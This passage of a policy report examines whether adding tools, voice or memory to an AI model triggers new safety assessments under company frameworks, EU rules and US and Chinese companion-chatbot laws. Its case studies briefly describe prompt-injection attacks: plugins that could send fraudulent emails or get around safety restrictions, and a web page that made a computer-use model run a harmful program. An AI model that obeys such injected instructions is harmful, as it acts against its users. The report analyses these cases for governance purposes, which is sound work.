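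Anthropic's current policy commits it to less when a model crosses a threshold than the previous version did. The previous version committed the company to reducing its own risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The current one separates Anthropic's plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. That concern is reasonable, but under this policy a model can cross a threshold without Anthropic having promised to do everything it thinks developers should do at that point.

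#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in one of the ways the company foresees. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm.

Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before releasing it. It repeats the assessment for a later version if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. To decide whether a repeat is needed, it runs a smaller check after a round of post-training. Adding a memory or email tool involves no such training, so it wouldn't automatically trigger this check.

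The safety decision for a voice depends on how the developer adds it. A separate program that reads replies aloud leaves the model unchanged, but a speech-to-speech model has different weights. Google DeepMind takes a model's modality into account when it checks for new capabilities.

Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind tries to anticipate additions by testing models with the kinds of harness people are likely to build around them. It also monitors models after release and may revise its assessment if something goes wrong.

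The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The same criticism applies to the triggers in all three frameworks, because each company decides for itself whether a feature is "significant" or a capability "meaningful". If a company decides against an assessment, outsiders may never learn that it considered the question.

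A developer's decision can also depend on its competitors' safeguards. Google DeepMind considers how well other public models are protected. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, but it must announce the change, remain more protective than that developer, and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase. These conditions limit the problem of a baseline that rises with every release, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

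### The European rules

#### What Annex XIII covers

The European Union places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model that took fewer, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

Three of the four additions appear in the annex in some form. It refers to a model's "input and output modalities" (which include speech), "its level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to". It doesn't name memory, although the European Commission might consider it as part of a model's wider capabilities. The Commission says in its guidance on AI agents that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation.

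The annex therefore gives regulators a reason to look again at a smaller model that has gained a powerful tool, but it doesn't require a new assessment each time someone adds one. It makes little difference to a model that has passed the computing threshold, since the stricter duties already apply.

#### The Code of Practice

Developers can use a voluntary code to show that they are meeting those duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's affordances as sources of systemic risk in their own right, including access to tools, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. The code also requires a developer to update its report on a model if something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risks. Access to additional tools is one example it gives of a change that could do this.

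The code gives the clearest yes to the question about an unchanged model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its European and Californian obligations, has a similar rule. OpenAI may need to update its report on a model if the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". Every six months, the company also considers whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

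| Policy | What can lead to a new assessment | An added tool | An added voice or memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A significant new feature that could bring the model to a threshold and makes earlier reports inapplicable | Possible | Unlikely, unless the safeguards depended on its absence |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A release significantly more capable than the models already analysed | Possible, if the company judges the gain large enough | Unlikely |
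| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | A later version with meaningful new capabilities | Not automatic | Not automatic |
| Samwald and colleagues' European code | A material change that undermines the case for accepting the risk | Yes, if the change is material | Possible |

All of these rules concern the most capable models and the largest risks. The AI Act treats ordinary products more lightly. According to the European Commission, changes to an AI system have no legal consequences in principle. The main exception is a high-risk system, such as certain software for law enforcement, which may need a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The Commission's guidance lists August 2026 as the start of the main high-risk duties, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

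### Four release decisions

#### ChatGPT plugins, March 2023

OpenAI introduced plugins before it had a Preparedness Framework, which it first published that December. The plugins let ChatGPT use other companies' services, browse the web and run code. OpenAI said they would give the model access to recent information and let it act for users. It also warned that its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions or carry out prompt injections.

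OpenAI responded by releasing the plugins gradually and limiting what they could do. It began with a small group of users and developers, restricted the browser to retrieving pages, and ran code in a sandbox without internet access.

Within months, security researchers had demonstrated prompt injections through plugins, much as OpenAI's testers had predicted. OpenAI switched off the browsing feature in July 2023 because it sometimes displayed the full text of web pages in ways their owners had not intended. It closed the plugin system in 2024 and replaced it with customised versions of ChatGPT. The gradual release helped the company discover problems, some of which were found by users.

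#### Anthropic's computer use, October 2024

Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the ability to operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. It released the feature to developers as a public test. The company assessed the updated model, including this ability, and concluded that the model did not need stronger safeguards under the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force.

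Anthropic argued that this was a reason to release the feature early. It reasoned that computer use might make catastrophic risks worse once models were more capable, so it was better to learn about the problems while the stakes were lower. The company warned developers that Claude might obey instructions on a web page even when they conflicted with the user's, and recommended running it on isolated machines with little access to sensitive data.

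Two days later, a security researcher showed that a malicious web page could make Claude download and run a harmful program. The demonstration supported Anthropic's warning. It also showed that the threshold decision covered little of the immediate danger, since a model that was far from helping anyone build a biological weapon could still be unsafe to leave logged in to a bank account.

Browser tests of Opus 5 in 2026 showed that defences had improved. Early release may have helped, but there is no way to know how quickly the company would have progressed with private testing alone.

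#### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

ChatGPT agent combined a web browser, a research tool and a terminal that could run code. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. OpenAI has since said it generally does this when it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

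The precaution concerned a newly trained model as well as its tools, so it's unclear whether the tools alone would have led to it. The laboratory trial with beginners was inconclusive and didn't test an agent, so it doesn't settle whether the precaution was necessary.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent without memory to reduce the risk that a prompt injection could steal remembered information, according to its system card. The company also required the agent to get the user's confirmation before some consequential actions and to refuse certain high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers.

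Leaving memory out removed one source of private data, but an agent logged in to someone's email could still reach plenty. Three months later OpenAI brought a similar agent to its own web browser. The company later admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, so its caution about the first release seems justified, though that doesn't settle how much risk it should have accepted in later releases.

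#### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI would have had to assess GPT-6 Astra even without new features, because it was a new model. But access to tools helped determine both how dangerous it was and the conditions for its release.

OpenAI announced in August that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity ability in Astra. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and limits on network and tool access (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI connected these changes to the attack on Hugging Face, although Astra had not taken part in it. The new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*,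 2026).

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* explains that "with the right tools and access", the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. It restricted the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers and had the public version refuse advanced cyber requests. It went ahead because it judged that stronger safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk.

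The thresholds gave OpenAI a warning before it had a finished plan. If a model became Critical, the 2025 framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out those safeguards. The company also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

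Restricting the public version does little to reduce the risks before release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for each stage, with sandboxes for research, close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for public release.

Only the last two decisions depended on whether a model might cross a threshold. In the others, and in the decision to leave out memory, the companies mainly addressed prompt injection and other everyday harms with restrictions they designed for each feature.

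### Harms below the thresholds

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic describes catastrophic risks as those that threaten human existence or fundamentally destabilise global systems. OpenAI's framework for meeting legal requirements sets a lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

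Fraud, attachment and bad advice usually harm people one at a time. People reported less than $1 billion in AI-related losses to the FBI for 2025. If automated calls doubled those losses, the total would still be far below the $100 billion or more in OpenAI's definition. Similarly, a chatbot could give dangerous medical advice to many people without the resulting deaths forming a single catastrophic event.

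OpenAI sets a high bar because it wants the most severe risks to get attention in proportion to their size, and its other safety work covers lesser harms. Anthropic similarly points to its usage policy and its research on social effects to cover lesser harms. A biological attack and a misleading answer about medication need different tests and experts, so it is reasonable to manage them separately. The weakness is that the lesser harms may have no threshold at which a company has promised to stop.

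#### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's original framework tracked persuasion, and the company used that category to rate GPT-4o's voice as low risk. It removed that category in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI would manage persuasion risks through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

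Under its framework, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as standards for showing where a piece of media came from.

OpenAI doesn't explain which criteria persuasion failed. The better argument is that it failed on severity, since nobody has shown that chatbots' persuasion has caused damage on the scale OpenAI requires, and most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months. Difficulty of measurement probably wasn't the main obstacle, because Hackenburg and colleagues later measured the persuasive effects of 19 models with considerable precision. Persuasion doesn't clearly fail the "net new" criterion either. OpenAI counts a harm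 as new if AI makes it possible at a new scale or cost, and cheap automated phone calls might qualify.

Other companies and regulators still treat manipulation as a risk. Google DeepMind has a Critical Capability Level for a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It calls this level exploratory and recommends less costly security than it otherwise might, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI's framework for European and Californian law also covers harmful manipulation but sets no detailed levels for it. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

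Monitoring could reveal a coordinated influence campaign that no test of a single conversation would detect. On its own, it works less well as protection for a new voice or memory feature, because people may become attached to the product or rely on its advice before the company notices a pattern. A company can also test these features before release, as OpenAI did when it helped compare ChatGPT's voices with text.

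Some of the AI Act's protections apply even when a system poses no catastrophic risk. The European Commission says the Act's ban on harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people may require developers to build safeguards into AI agents. Chatbots also have to tell people that they are talking to AI. The Act bans systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, so an employer could not generally use a voice assistant to judge its staff's moods. That ban doesn't cover a companion chatbot that someone talks to at home.

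#### Companion chatbots in New York and California

Two American states have passed laws aimed more directly at attachment. New York's took effect in November 2025 and covers AI companions that simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Its definition of a companion includes retaining information from earlier conversations to personalise later ones. Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human, repeat this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, and have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

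California's Senate Bill 243 took effect in January 2026 and applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions. Operators must publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Operators who know that a user is a child must also remind her every three hours that she should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

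In both states, adding memory could help bring an ordinary chatbot under regulation. Adding a voice matters less directly. California exempts some voice-activated home devices, provided they don't sustain a relationship across interactions or produce replies likely to provoke an emotional response. These definitions come closer than the company frameworks to treating an added feature as a reason for new duties, but neither law requires the operator to show that the feature is safe before releasing it.

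A second, stricter California bill would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Its supporters wanted companies to have to show that a product was safe for children. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, arguing that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally prevent children from using these tools at all.

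The required reminders may not achieve much, because knowing that they were dealing with a machine did not reliably protect people in the experiments on sycophancy and telephone fraud. Reminders may still help a child who is confused about what she is talking to. For an adult who already knows, the procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts is probably more useful.

#### China's rules on human-like services

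China's rules on human-like interaction services, which took effect in July 2026, cover AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with its users. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025 that covered text, images, audio and video, so it applied to companions whether or not they had a voice.

The draft also proposed the most direct link between a new feature and a new assessment. A provider would have had to carry out a security assessment when it launched a human-like service, when it added related functions, or when new technology caused a major change to the service. It would also have needed one on reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. None of these triggers required a frontier model, so a small company with an engaging companion chatbot could have needed an assessment that none of the three company frameworks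 would require.

Under the same draft, providers would have had to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child, and have a person take over a conversation if a user explicitly mentioned suicide. They would also have had to watch for extreme emotions and signs of dependence. Such monitoring could help a provider intervene earlier than a reminder every few hours would. But to judge whether someone is becoming dependent, the provider has to analyse their private conversations, and its record of their emotional state could leak.
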